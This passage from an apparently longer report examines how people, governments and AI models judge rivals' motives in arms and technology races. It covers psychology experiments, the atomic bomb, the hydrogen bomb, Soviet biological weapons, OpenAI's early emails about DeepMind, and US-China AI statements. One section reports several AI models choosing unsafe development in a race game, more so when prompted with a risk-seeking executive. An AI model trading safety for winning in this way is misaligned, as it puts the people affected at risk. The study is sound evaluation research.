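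None of this evidence is very strong. Turning down the chips also protects China's own chipmakers, and the court rulings are about jobs. Officials in an authoritarian state may hide bad news from their superiors and punish people who raise the alarm. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new virus. American attitudes may also be changing. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. But such statements are easy to make, and each company still has reason to fear that the others will press ahead.

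## How accurately people and AI models judge a rival's motives

The decision to race can depend on a single number, such as the chance that the rival is hostile or how good it would be if the rival won safely. Governments rarely learn the right number afterwards, so researchers have mostly studied judgements that are easier to check. In laboratory games they set the payoffs themselves, and in surveys they can ask both sides of a conflict the same questions.

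### Competitive people expect competition

Kelley and Stahelski (1970), in *Social interaction basis of cooperators' and competitors' beliefs about others*, proposed what psychologists now call the triangle hypothesis. Drawing on earlier experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, they argued that cooperative people expect others to vary, while competitive people expect nearly everyone to be competitive. (If you plot people's own orientation against the orientations they expect in others, the cooperators' expectations cover the whole range and the competitors' shrink to a point, which makes a triangle.)

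Their explanation is that people's own conduct determines the behaviour they see in others. When a competitive player defects, a cooperative partner defects in self-defence, and the competitive player mistakes the partner for another competitor. A cooperative player who starts by cooperating learns which partners reciprocate and which take advantage. A competitor can therefore hold a false belief about people that fits everything he has experienced. A state that arms against every rival can make a similar mistake when they all arm against it.

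Schlenker and Goldman (1978), in *Cooperators and Competitors in Conflict*, tested the idea on 158 people. They sorted them into cooperators and noncooperators, then paired each with a partner of one kind or the other for a game whose payoffs favoured either cooperation or competition. Noncooperators expected competition and misidentified cooperative opponents, and neither the partner nor the payoffs changed their other perceptions. Cooperators judged an opponent by that opponent's behaviour. In mixed pairs, each player moved towards the other's behaviour, which did not fit the original theory so well because the cooperator was not the only one to change.

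The effect also seems to weaken when players have more moves to choose from. In another experiment, 70 women students took part in two conflicts. In the one that resembled Kelley and Stahelski's game, competitive players expected less variety among their opponents than cooperative players did. In the other, which offered a wider choice of actions, this difference disappeared, and the players' initial expectations had only weak effects on what followed. Governments have many more options than a player who can only cooperate or defect, so the trap may be easier for them to escape than the simplest games suggest. In *Role enactment versus typology* (1981), Bixenstine, Lowenfeld and Englehart thought that earlier tests had left the hypothesis in some doubt.

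The largest body of evidence comes from *Social Value Orientation, Expectations, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Pletzer, Balliet and colleagues, 2018), a meta-analysis of 33 studies with 4,793 participants. Most of these studies measured people's values by having them divide points between themselves and a stranger. In one question, a "prosocial" person gives each of them 500 points, an individualist takes 560 and leaves the stranger 300, and a competitor takes 490 and leaves the stranger 90, accepting fewer points for a bigger lead.

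Prosocial people expected modestly more cooperation than individualists and competitors did, by about 0.4 standard deviations. If expectations follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosocial person would expect more cooperation than a randomly chosen person from the other two groups about 61% of the time. Pletzer and colleagues found no significant difference between individualists and competitors, but only about 12% of people are competitors, so that comparison is imprecise.

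This figure excludes 15 older experiments, including Kelley and Stahelski's, because those classified people by the goal they chose in the game itself. Someone who says he means to compete has already partly revealed what he expects of the other player. Adding these experiments raises the difference to 0.64 standard deviations, so the early studies probably made the effect look bigger than it is.

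Another, simpler explanation is that people of every kind assume others resemble them. Aksoy and Weesie (2012), in *Beliefs about the social orientations of others*, estimated how much weight people gave to another person's payoff and to equality, and what they believed about the weights others gave. People with kinder values expected kinder values in others. But individualists expected the least variety in others' values, and competitors expected more. This counts against the triangle hypothesis, which predicts that competitors expect the least variety.

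Either explanation should make a government wary of its first impression of a rival, since an adviser's estimate of the rival's hostility partly reflects the adviser's own disposition. But a cooperative adviser is not necessarily right, because most of these studies recorded what people expected, not how accurate they were. A prosocial person who expects more cooperation may be too trusting.

### What the superpowers said they wanted

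In 1961 the American psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who spoke Russian, reported after visiting the Soviet Union that the Soviet picture of Americans was "curiously similar to our view of them". In *Perceiving a Competitor*, a review for the US Army War College, Abbe (2026) sees the same pattern today, with the United States and China each calling the other expansionist.

In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1985) surveyed the US Senate and a group of stand-ins for the Soviet political elite, and reviewed public statements from both countries. Each side ranked mutual disarmament first but thought the other would rather arm while its rival disarmed, a situation Plous called a perceptual dilemma.

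| Situation | What each side likes best | What each side thinks its rival likes best |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | To arm alone | To arm alone |
| Perceptual dilemma | Mutual disarmament | To arm alone |
| Stag hunt with accurate beliefs | Mutual disarmament | Mutual disarmament |

In all three situations, each side most wants to avoid disarming while the other arms. Both sides are mistaken in a perceptual dilemma, whereas in the earlier stag hunt only A was mistaken, because it overrated B's gain from building alone.

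In a later article, *The Nuclear Arms Race* (1993), Plous accepted that the two countries' preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War, but argued that a perceptual dilemma had become the better description.

The perceptual dilemma and the prisoner's dilemma call for different policies. In a second article, *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1987) put people in one of these situations against one of two strategies. One strategy matched whatever the player did, while the other began with some unconditional cooperation and then matched. Matching alone kept the competition going in both situations, which makes sense because two sides that copy each other's weapons will stay armed. Opening with cooperation produced significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma. Plous therefore recommended a clear series of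 disarmament steps with a time limit, which is close to Osgood's advice.

The experiment shows what would work if two countries were in a perceptual dilemma. The evidence on whether the superpowers were in one comes from the surveys, and politicians may not have admitted to wanting military superiority. A US senator or a Soviet official who wanted the other side to disarm alone could still tell a researcher that he wanted both sides to disarm. The stand-ins also may not have known what Soviet leaders privately wanted.

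The survey answers fit two stories equally well:

- Each side was honest about itself and wrong about the other, so they were in a perceptual dilemma.
- Each side was right about the other and less than honest about itself, so they were in a prisoner's dilemma.

Outsiders have less reason to flatter either country, but studies of their views point to different conclusions. In an Australian replication, federal parliamentarians, members of a chamber of commerce, soldiers and peace groups described the American-Soviet relationship as a prisoner's dilemma more often than as a perceptual dilemma, and often saw both countries as aggressive. Plous asked members of the Australian parliament and the Israeli Knesset to estimate what American and Soviet leaders wanted, and counts the results as evidence for a perceptual dilemma. Outsiders mostly had to judge from the two countries' conduct, and both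 sides arm in either dilemma, so the fact that they armed doesn't show which one they were in.

People's stated views of a rival may also differ somewhat from what they believe. Molnar and Heintz compared the beliefs people revealed through their choices in experiments with the estimates they gave when asked directly. In their direct estimates, people significantly overestimated how selfish others' motives were. So some of the senators may have held a milder view of Moscow than they stated.

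*Second-Order Zero-Sum Misbeliefs* (2025) reports, from 12 studies with 2,615 participants, that people have a stable tendency to overestimate how much others believe that one person's gain must be another's loss. If two governments both made this mistake, each would expect the other to be harder to bargain with than it was.

Actions such as Gorbachev's unilateral halt to nuclear testing are better evidence of motives in the Cold War than any of these surveys, though a self-interested leader who was short of money might have done the same.

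### Taking the rival's point of view

Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking*, ran parallel survey experiments in the United States and China to test whether asking people to imagine a rival's side helps correct misjudgements that come from seeing only their own. They found the habits of thought behind the security dilemma in both countries. Taking the other country's perspective changed which policies people wanted, but it often made them favour escalation over cooperation, especially when they felt that the rival threatened their identity or goals.

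This makes sense because imagining a rival adds no new facts about it. An American who already thinks China wants to drive the United States out of Asia will imagine a Chinese leader planning to do so, while one who thinks China is afraid will imagine a frightened leader. Abbe therefore recommends "perspective seeking", or looking for information that could prove one's picture of the rival wrong.

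Reminding people of reassuring facts may not help much either. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, ran parallel experiments in both countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They reminded people of one of four things that scholars expect to ease a security dilemma: that defensive weapons can look different from offensive ones, that the two economies depend on each other, that both countries have nuclear weapons, and that each side's fear increases the other's. None of these reminders easily reduced the sense of threat.

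A reminder in a survey is a very weak treatment, though. Reading that defensive weapons can be recognised is weaker evidence of a rival's motives than watching it scrap its offensive ones. A stronger version of one of these messages did have an effect in a smaller experiment, where 127 American adults watched real CNN interviews about economic ties with China. Those who saw the ties presented more positively made fewer pre-emptive strikes against Chinese opponents, while a more negative presentation made people angrier and more likely to strike.

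Unlike any of these experiments, *Effort versus accuracy* (Landau-Wells, 2024) measured whether people understood the other side correctly, with 839 Americans and two divisive issues, climate change and illegal immigration. Half the participants rated how much each of nine possible harms worried them, from bodily injury to a loss of status for their group. The other half guessed how people who were worried about the issue would answer. A guess counted as accurate if it fell within the range of answers that people worried about the issue gave or could plausibly have given.

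| Issue | Accuracy of guessers who also thought the issue dangerous | Accuracy of guessers who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal immigration | 80% | 60% |
| Climate change | 86% | 59% |

The guessers who did not share the worry did no better than chance. They do seem to have tried, because their wrong guesses were closer to the truth than random ones, but they had the wrong picture of the people they were imagining. Thinking about those people's emotions first did not significantly help, and sharing their politics mattered less than sharing their belief in the danger.

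Even the good scores may not reflect much insight. Someone who fears climate change can guess why others fear it by reporting his own reasons, but such projection works only when the other person is similar to him. The same projection may explain the triangle results.

If Landau-Wells's result applies to governments, officials who sincerely try to understand a rival's fear of their country could still get it wrong, because few of them believe their country is a threat. Their task would also be harder than the one in the experiment, where nobody was lying and a wide range of answers counted as correct. But intelligence services know far more about a particular foreign leader than the participants knew about worried strangers.

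### Power, groups and officials

In a July 2021 study of 880 adults in Beijing, people who imagined leading a much more powerful country than their neighbour saw the neighbour as slightly more threatening than did people who imagined leading an equally strong one. Both groups read that the neighbour would have its first nuclear bomb within six months, and that there was a 10% chance it would eventually use its nuclear weapons to attack. The leaders of the more powerful country were told they had a 90% chance of destroying the nuclear programme if they tried, while the others were told they had a 10% chance.

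In a similar experiment with 1,434 Americans in May 2024, participants who led a powerful country were more convinced that the neighbour had aggressive intentions than those who led a weak one. They were also much keener to attack, partly because an attack was more likely to work. A 2020 survey of 245 members of the Russian elite fits this pattern. Those who thought Russian power was rising were more likely to see the United States, NATO and Ukraine as threats, although nationalism could explain both opinions.

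The proposed explanation is that feeling powerful makes people rely more on intuition and existing beliefs. Another possibility is that people take a danger more seriously when they can do something about it. In a technology race, either mechanism could make the leader more suspicious as its lead grew, which is when reassuring its rival would be least risky.

Leaders usually decide with advisers, who could in principle correct their mistakes. *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), by Carly Wayne, Kertzer and colleagues, compared how groups and individuals judged an adversary's resolve, meaning its willingness to stand firm. Groups started with significantly higher estimates and changed them less in response to new information. A rival may be resolute without being hostile, so this result does not show that groups exaggerate hostility. But it does suggest that a small concession is less likely to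 change a group's view of a rival than an individual's.

Kertzer and colleagues found in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (2022) that groups were just as prone as individuals to several errors that favour conflict. One is reactive devaluation, in which people think less of a proposal because the other side made it, as Dulles did with Soviet concessions. Giving the group a leader did not significantly reduce the errors, nor did giving members equal say or making the group more diverse.

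Most of these experiments tested ordinary members of the public, but there is little reason to think that officials would avoid the same errors, even if they know more about the rival. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Kertzer examined 162 pairs of results from experiments run on both political elites and the public, and concluded that political scientists overstate the differences between the two groups.

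Kai Quek's experiments on costly signals suggest that the sender of a signal may also misjudge how the other side will read it. In *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016), Quek let some players pay to show they were determined to stand firm. Determined players were more likely to pay, as the theory predicts, but their opponents did not back down as often as the payers expected. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021) found that "reducible" costs, which the sender gets back by keeping its word, could add credibility even when they were low, while other kinds of cost did so only when they were high. This is encouraging for the deposits that Patell and Guest propose, although Quek's experiments did not involve a possible superintelligence.

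In the reassurance experiment described earlier, players saw their partner make a real choice and then guessed the partner's type correctly well over half the time. People can learn something about motives from behaviour. The results here suggest that they do worse when they have to rely on imagination, and that a strong first impression can stop them from learning.

### AI models in a race game

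Governments and companies may increasingly ask AI models for advice on rivals, so it matters how well the models judge motives. The closest evidence is from *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI models playing a simple AI race game with 341 people who had played it in an earlier study.

Two companies each choose between safe and unsafe development in every round:

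- Safe development moves a company forward by 1 and unsafe development by 1.5. Unsafe development also earns more in the round itself.
- The race lasts at least five rounds, and after that there is a 20% chance that each round is the last.
- The company that is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, and a tie splits it.
- The winner may then lose everything. The chance of this is the share of rounds in which it chose unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

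Under these rules, each company has reason to worry about the other. If both develop safely for nine rounds, each ends with a payoff of 59. If one of them chooses unsafe development just once, it wins the whole prize. Even at the highest risk level, its chance of losing everything is only 10%, and its expected payoff is about 99.

The table shows how often each kind of player chose unsafe development in the first five rounds. The last column comes from a statistical analysis of which facts best predicted a player's next choice.

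| Player | Unsafe choices | Best predictor of the next choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Who was ahead, and by how much |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | The opponent's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | The risk level |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stood out |
| People | 56% | The opponent's last move |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | The risk level |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | The risk level |

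GPT-5.4-nano chose unsafe development about as often as people did, but apparently for different reasons. The opponent's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people and only 7% for this model. People also varied far more. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of play into eleven common patterns, and people showed all eleven, while nearly all the Claude models' games fell into two.

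A player's reasons are easy to mistake. Claude Opus 5 played against a copy of itself, and both developed unsafely in almost every low-risk game and almost never in high-risk ones. Their moves matched, so each seemed to be copying the other's last move, although neither needed to respond to the other. An observer of two governments could similarly mistake separate reactions to the same danger for mutual escalation or a truce.

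A single line in the prompt could also change a model's apparent character. Giving models the most risk-seeking description of their company's executive, instead of the most cautious one, raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. So a model's record in one setting is poor evidence of what it would do for a user who gave it different instructions. Among people, risk appetite, tested before the game, had almost no relation to how they played.

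Some models may not have followed the game at all. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed comprehension test to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. Larger and newer models are much better at such calculations, so this result is weak evidence about them, but it is a reason to check that a model can follow a game before interpreting its moves as strategy.

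The bigger limitation is that the game contains no hidden motives to judge. Both companies have the same payoffs and know them, and nobody asked the players what they thought their opponent wanted. A person who developed unsafely after the opponent did so might have wanted revenge, only been trying to keep up, or concluded that the opponent was hostile. Testing how well the models judge motives would require a game with several secret types of player, where the models had to state how likely each type was before they moved.

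Even a model that passed such a test might not use that ability when choosing its moves. In repeated-game experiments by Akata and others, cited by Pham and colleagues, a model could predict its opponent's pattern of play but did not immediately act on the prediction. Asking the model for its prediction before each move improved both coordination and scores.

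## What rivals believed in five technology races

Researchers who test how people judge a rival's motives usually know the right answer because they set the payoffs. In a real race, the answer may come out decades later in captured papers, memoirs or court exhibits, and it is often incomplete. Four of the five races below have left such records. The fifth, between the United States and China over AI, is still going on, so the evidence is mostly what each side says in public.

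### The atomic bomb

Many of the scientists who built the first atomic bomb joined the project because they thought Germany might get one first. They had good reasons to think so. According to HistoryNet, German scientists had made the key discovery and had started work on uranium two years before the Americans. The Germans had also quickly rebuilt a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, an ingredient for a uranium reactor, after Allied commandos and bombers damaged it.

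This fear combined beliefs about Hitler's intentions and Germany's progress. Few people have since doubted that Hitler would have used an atomic bomb, but Germany was far from having one.

The Americans learned this through the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies across Europe looking for signs of German nuclear work. According to the Nuclear Museum, two Italian physicists, Edoardo Amaldi and Gian Carlo Wick, told Allied intelligence that a German bomb would take at least a decade. Neither had worked for the Germans, so they were guessing.

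Much better evidence came in November 1944, when the team found the papers of German physicists at the university in Strasbourg. U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, who called the papers "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even on reactors. The Concord Review's *A German Bomb* (2023), which reprints a passage by the historian Rick Atkinson, shows how small the German effort was. Scientists on a supposedly urgent military project had to file a special certificate to buy two slide rules. The mission's commander, Boris Pash, reported that the Germans had still not reached the point the Americans had reached by early 1941.

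Belief in a German bomb was a major reason the American project began, but the work continued after that belief was corrected. The Strasbourg papers turned up eight months before the first American test, and Germany surrendered two months before it. Goudsmit later recalled telling an American officer it was wonderful that the Germans had no bomb, since the United States would not need to use its own. The officer replied that if the United States had such a weapon, it would use it.

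By then the project had other purposes. The United States was still fighting Japan and had spent close to two billion dollars on the bomb, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, when he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up trying to build one. He later described colleagues who stayed for reasons that did not depend on Germany. Some wanted to know whether the bomb would work, others hoped it would save American lives in the Pacific, and others worried about their careers.

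The original decision was still reasonable, even though the belief behind it was false. In the stag hunt described earlier, a side that would lose 100 if it alone held back should build when it thinks its rival has more than about a 0.5% chance of building. Nobody in 1942 could have put the chance of a German bomb that low.

A few writers doubt that the Germans were so far behind. The Rider Institute (2024) argues that the Alsos mission failed to investigate many German organisations and sites properly, and that any evidence of more advanced work might still be classified. This minority view relies more on gaps in the search than on evidence of such work.

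Historians disagree more seriously about why the German physicists achieved so little. After the war, some of the physicists encouraged the idea that they had held back for moral reasons. British intelligence had secretly recorded ten of them at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and their astonishment at the news of Hiroshima suggests that they did not know how to build a bomb. If they had held back on purpose, the Allies would have misjudged the people Hitler depended on, even though they were right about Hitler himself.

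### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, earlier than most American officials had expected. The United States then had to decide whether to develop the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super. The Atomic Energy Commission warned, in a report published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that one such bomb could obliterate 100 square miles or more.

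The commission's scientific advisers, under J. Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb on 30 October. Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* quotes the majority's hope that the United States could provide "by example some limitations on the totality of war".

The majority did not count on Stalin to follow this example. It argued that an American Super would not deter the Soviet Union from building one, and that if the Soviets used theirs, the Americans could retaliate about as effectively with ordinary atomic bombs. The minority, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon evil "in any light" and linked American restraint to a proposal for a worldwide pledge.

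President Truman decided on 31 January 1950 to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. By the usual account, he asked his advisers only whether the Russians could build one. When the advisers said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice, taking Soviet intentions for granted.

Later evidence suggests that he was right about those intentions. According to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*, the Soviet government asked the physicist Igor Tamm in June 1948 to help study whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible, and Tamm's group included the young Andrei Sakharov. The government acted partly on a mistaken belief about the American programme. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* explains that reports from the spy Klaus Fuchs were so elaborate that Soviet leaders took them as proof of an intensive American effort. The American work was then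 modest and theoretical.

Sakharov, the main designer of the Soviet bomb and later a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and Lavrenty Beria, who ran the Soviet nuclear project, would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness or stupidity. He thought they would have kept building either way, to avoid the trap or to take advantage of the mistake. Dulles later explained away Soviet concessions in much the same way.

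If Sakharov was right, American restraint would not have changed what Stalin wanted. Truman's decision could still have been wrong, because the United States might have been safe without the hydrogen bomb for a few more years. The physicist Herbert York, a former head of the Livermore weapons laboratory, made this case in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975). He thought the United States could have relied on its large stock of atomic bombs while it waited for a Soviet test, and then caught up quickly. He concluded that Oppenheimer's committee had been basically correct.

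The dates of the tests support York. The Americans tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union did not test a comparable design until three years later. Many people believed the gap was only ten months, because the Soviet Union announced a hydrogen bomb in August 1953, but *Sakharov's H-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1990) describes that device as a large fission bomb with some thermonuclear boosting. Those who feared a Soviet lead were therefore right about Stalin's wishes but probably overestimated how soon he could fulfil them.

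Scholars still disagree about how much the Soviet designers learned from American work. If they relied heavily on spies or on fallout from American tests, American restraint might have delayed the Soviet bomb even though Stalin badly wanted it. Scientific American describes Sakharov's account of where the successful design came from as puzzlingly vague.

Sakharov's judgement of Stalin also has limits. He was a physicist in his twenties when Truman made his decision, and he had no part in Stalin's strategic planning. Stalin died in March 1953, more than two years before the Soviet Union tested its first full hydrogen bomb, and his successors might have interpreted continued American restraint differently.

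Oppenheimer's opposition to the super bomb was less absolute than it looked. At the 1954 hearing that cost him his security clearance, he agreed that the statement he had signed said such a bomb should never be produced. But he also said that the committee's opposition had not been "unqualified and permanent", according to the exchange printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*. He changed his mind after Edward Teller's work in 1951 showed that the bomb was practical. According to Milestone Documents, he did so largely because he thought the Soviets would inevitably build one and they had shown no interest in negotiating.

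### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up its biological weapons. The Americans destroyed their stockpiles over the next three years, and in April 1972 they and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons. The British draft of the treaty had included inspections, but the two superpowers removed them.

However, according to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Communist Party's Central Committee had already approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme at the end of 1971. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities. The biologist Max Perutz, writing in The New York Review of Books, puts its eventual workforce at 60,000.

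Many people in the West thought the Soviets would not bother with weapons that the Americans had discarded as useless, a belief that an expert interviewed by PBS calls completely untrue. Inside the Soviet programme, many people mistakenly thought the Americans had hidden their weapons rather than given them up.

The best-known account of the Soviet side is *Biohazard*, by Ken Alibek, who became deputy head of Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that did much of the weapons work. He writes that "we didn't believe a word of Nixon's announcement". A medical research unit at Fort Detrick, the former centre of the American programme, kept growing, and Alibek and his colleagues assumed that it hid weapons work, as Biopreparat did. Some prominent Americans had similar suspicions about their own government. Alibek was a teenager in 1969 and joined the Soviet programme several years later,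 so his account is better evidence of what its members believed by then than of how they first reacted to Nixon.

In December 1991 Alibek visited four American sites with a Soviet delegation. Before they left, he writes, the head of Biopreparat told one of the delegates to come back with evidence that the Americans were making weapons, whatever the delegation saw. At Fort Detrick the delegates insisted on seeing a suspicious round building, which contained a pile of greyish powder. A colonel tasted the powder and found it was road salt. In Arkansas, Alibek saw waste tanks with cracked insulation, a floor covered in dust and a notebook from 1973. Another officer stopped the bus there to climb a water tower.

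By then Alibek was convinced that the American programme had ended, but the military members of the delegation, who had seen the same buildings, were not. Inspectors could establish what was at the four sites, but a determined sceptic could always suspect that the programme continued somewhere else.

It is much harder to know what Soviet leaders believed in 1971. Alibek came to think that the most senior officials must have known there was no American programme, because their excellent intelligence services never found any real evidence of one. He thinks they kept claiming it existed to give their staff "a sense of urgency". Perutz goes further and says that the Soviet authorities saw the treaty as a chance to gain a monopoly.

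Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, offers a more bureaucratic explanation. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted to bring genetic engineering to the Soviet Union and found that a military purpose would help him get support. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing weapons programme, had to persuade officers who thought nuclear weapons made the programme unnecessary.

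Zilinskas infers that Smirnov probably told his audience that the Americans had moved their work to private companies and universities. They had reasons to believe him. Soviet military intelligence routinely exaggerated American threats, and in 1970 an American army journal had published an article about weapons that would affect only certain ethnic groups. In the Soviet Union, such an article would almost always have meant that the government approved of the idea, so Soviet officers may have assumed the same of the American one. The papers that record the decision are still secret, so this account of Smirnov's argument is a reconstruction.

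An American deception operation should also have strengthened the false belief. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army gave Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent falsely told Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The National Security Council learned of the operation only in early 1971, and it ended by the middle of that year.

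Opinions differ about whether American disinformation affected the Soviet programme. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in their 2012 history of the programme, suggested the disinformation might have encouraged the Soviets, who apparently increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly thought the Americans were doing the same. Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress he had concluded from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that the disinformation did not affect the decision to violate the treaty.

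These claims are compatible, since a false belief could have increased the production of one weapon without causing the whole programme. Leitenberg also notes that there is no mention of the disinformation in the Central Committee papers he obtained. But those papers start in 1986, so its absence from them is weak evidence about 1971.

Nixon might still have renounced biological weapons if he had known the truth about the Soviets. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had argued for renunciation, still defends it in PBS's *Plague War*, although some other countries went ahead. The United States already had nuclear weapons, so it gained little from biological ones, and developing them would have shown other countries how to destroy whole nations. This argument holds even if the rival is hostile. The West's misplaced trust may have done more harm by making governments less watchful and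 a treaty without inspections seem good enough.

President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, but the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that Russia later returned to denying it. According to Leitenberg, three Russian military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014, so no one outside could tell whether offensive work had stopped.

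### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's founders started the company partly because they feared what Google might do with advanced AI. Google had bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014. Elon Musk, one of the founders, later sued OpenAI, and the dispute has made many of the founders' early emails public.

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The message is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

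By September 2017 the founders were discussing the aims of DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, in even stronger terms. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk, in emails published by OpenAI (2024), that they shared his concern that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship". According to AI Directory, Brockman recalled at the 2026 trial that Musk had once asked over dinner whether Hassabis was evil.

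These emails are good evidence of what OpenAI's founders believed, because the founders wrote them privately and years before the lawsuit. They are much weaker evidence about Hassabis. The founders mostly stated their fear of a dictatorship without giving evidence for it. Sutskever and Brockman wrote only that Hassabis could create one, which might be true of anyone who controlled a powerful enough system, whatever their aims. A proper test of the founders' fear would need records from Google and DeepMind.

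Musk's view of DeepMind's capabilities was also pessimistic, partly on purpose. He wrote in 2016 that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". This may be sound advice for a company deciding how hard to recruit, but as the race models showed, it is more dangerous for one deciding how much to spend on safety.

The belief affected OpenAI from the start. Musk wanted to announce a $1 billion commitment so that the new laboratory would not look hopeless beside Google and Facebook. On launch day in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's staff "to try to kill it". OpenAI soon raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000.

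The rivalry also put pressure on OpenAI's non-profit structure, which was meant to keep it working for the public. In 2017 the founders concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing and that a for-profit company could raise the money. When Musk read that China planned to lead the world in AI by 2030, he wrote that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop", and called this perhaps "another reason to change course". Brockman agreed. OpenAI might have needed the money without any rivals, but fear of them made the need seem more urgent.

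The founders then began to fear one another. Musk asked for initial control of the new company and said his control would soon fall. Sutskever and Brockman replied that he might keep it once the company was close to AGI, even if he didn't intend to now. They argued that it made no sense to guard against a dictatorship by Hassabis with a structure that would let Musk become a dictator. PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case* quotes a message in which Musk's adviser Shivon Zilis told him that the two men wanted "an ironclad agreement" that nobody would have absolute control of AGI.

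In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgement because they did not understand his "cost function", and they asked whether AGI was really his main motivation. The three had worked together for almost two years and were still unsure of each other's motives, which makes their confidence about a competitor's philosophy look poorly founded. It also suggests that trying to make sure nobody had to be trusted with so much power would be more reliable than working out whether Musk or Hassabis was trustworthy.

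Musk left OpenAI in February 2018, and the company added a for-profit arm in 2019. Some of its staff later left to found Anthropic, and Musk started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. The attempt to stop one company from winning therefore helped create a race between several. That may have made a dictatorship by a single company less likely, but it also gave each company more rivals to worry about.

At least one founder thought losing would be better than winning recklessly. In January 2018 Brockman wrote that it "doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI should not be willing to destroy the world in a close race. He preferred a rival's safe victory to a disaster, which corresponds to a value gap below 1 in the race models.

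How much the fear of DeepMind influenced these decisions is debatable. The fear was sincere, but it also helped the founders recruit people who wanted a mission and explain why they needed so much money. The public record is also selective, because both sides released emails to help their case in a lawsuit. OpenAI published its 2024 collection to show that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company. Many passages are blacked out.

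### The United States and China in 2026

No archives are open for the current race between the United States and China. Governments' public statements are weaker evidence than private emails, because governments are also addressing voters, companies and each other. It helps to separate what governments say from what people infer from it.

ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) describes the positions the US and China took in September, shortly before a meeting between President Trump and Xi Jinping. The table adds two possible inferences from each position.

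| What was said | If the speaker fears the rival | If the speaker has another motive |
|---|---|---|
| Trump: the country that leads in AI "wins", and regulation could help China overtake the United States | China would not hold back if the United States did | Trump opposes regulation anyway |
| United States: China is making "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American AI systems | China will take any advantage it can get | American companies want protection from cheaper competitors |
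| China: the United States is suppressing Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry" | The United States wants lasting dominance | China wants access to better chips |

None of these statements directly describes what the other government would do with a decisive lead. Trump says that leading matters, and China's complaint is about companies and markets. Readers who already think the rival wants to rule the world can easily find support for their view in these statements, but so can readers who think the argument is mostly about trade.

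Experts and company leaders were more willing to combine rivalry with cooperation. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that slowing AI down worldwide would require cooperation with China. He also said that the United States should slow China's progress and keep restricting chip sales. China's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" in response, and the state-run Global Times called his proposals a "Cold War playbook". Amodei was probably serious about cooperating, but Beijing paid more attention to the restrictions.

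The former Chinese ambassador Cui Tiankai told a defence conference in Beijing that there was a growing need for the two countries to cooperate on AI. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on China at Johns Hopkins University, thought a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, but that the two presidents needed only to acknowledge that AI posed risks to both countries.

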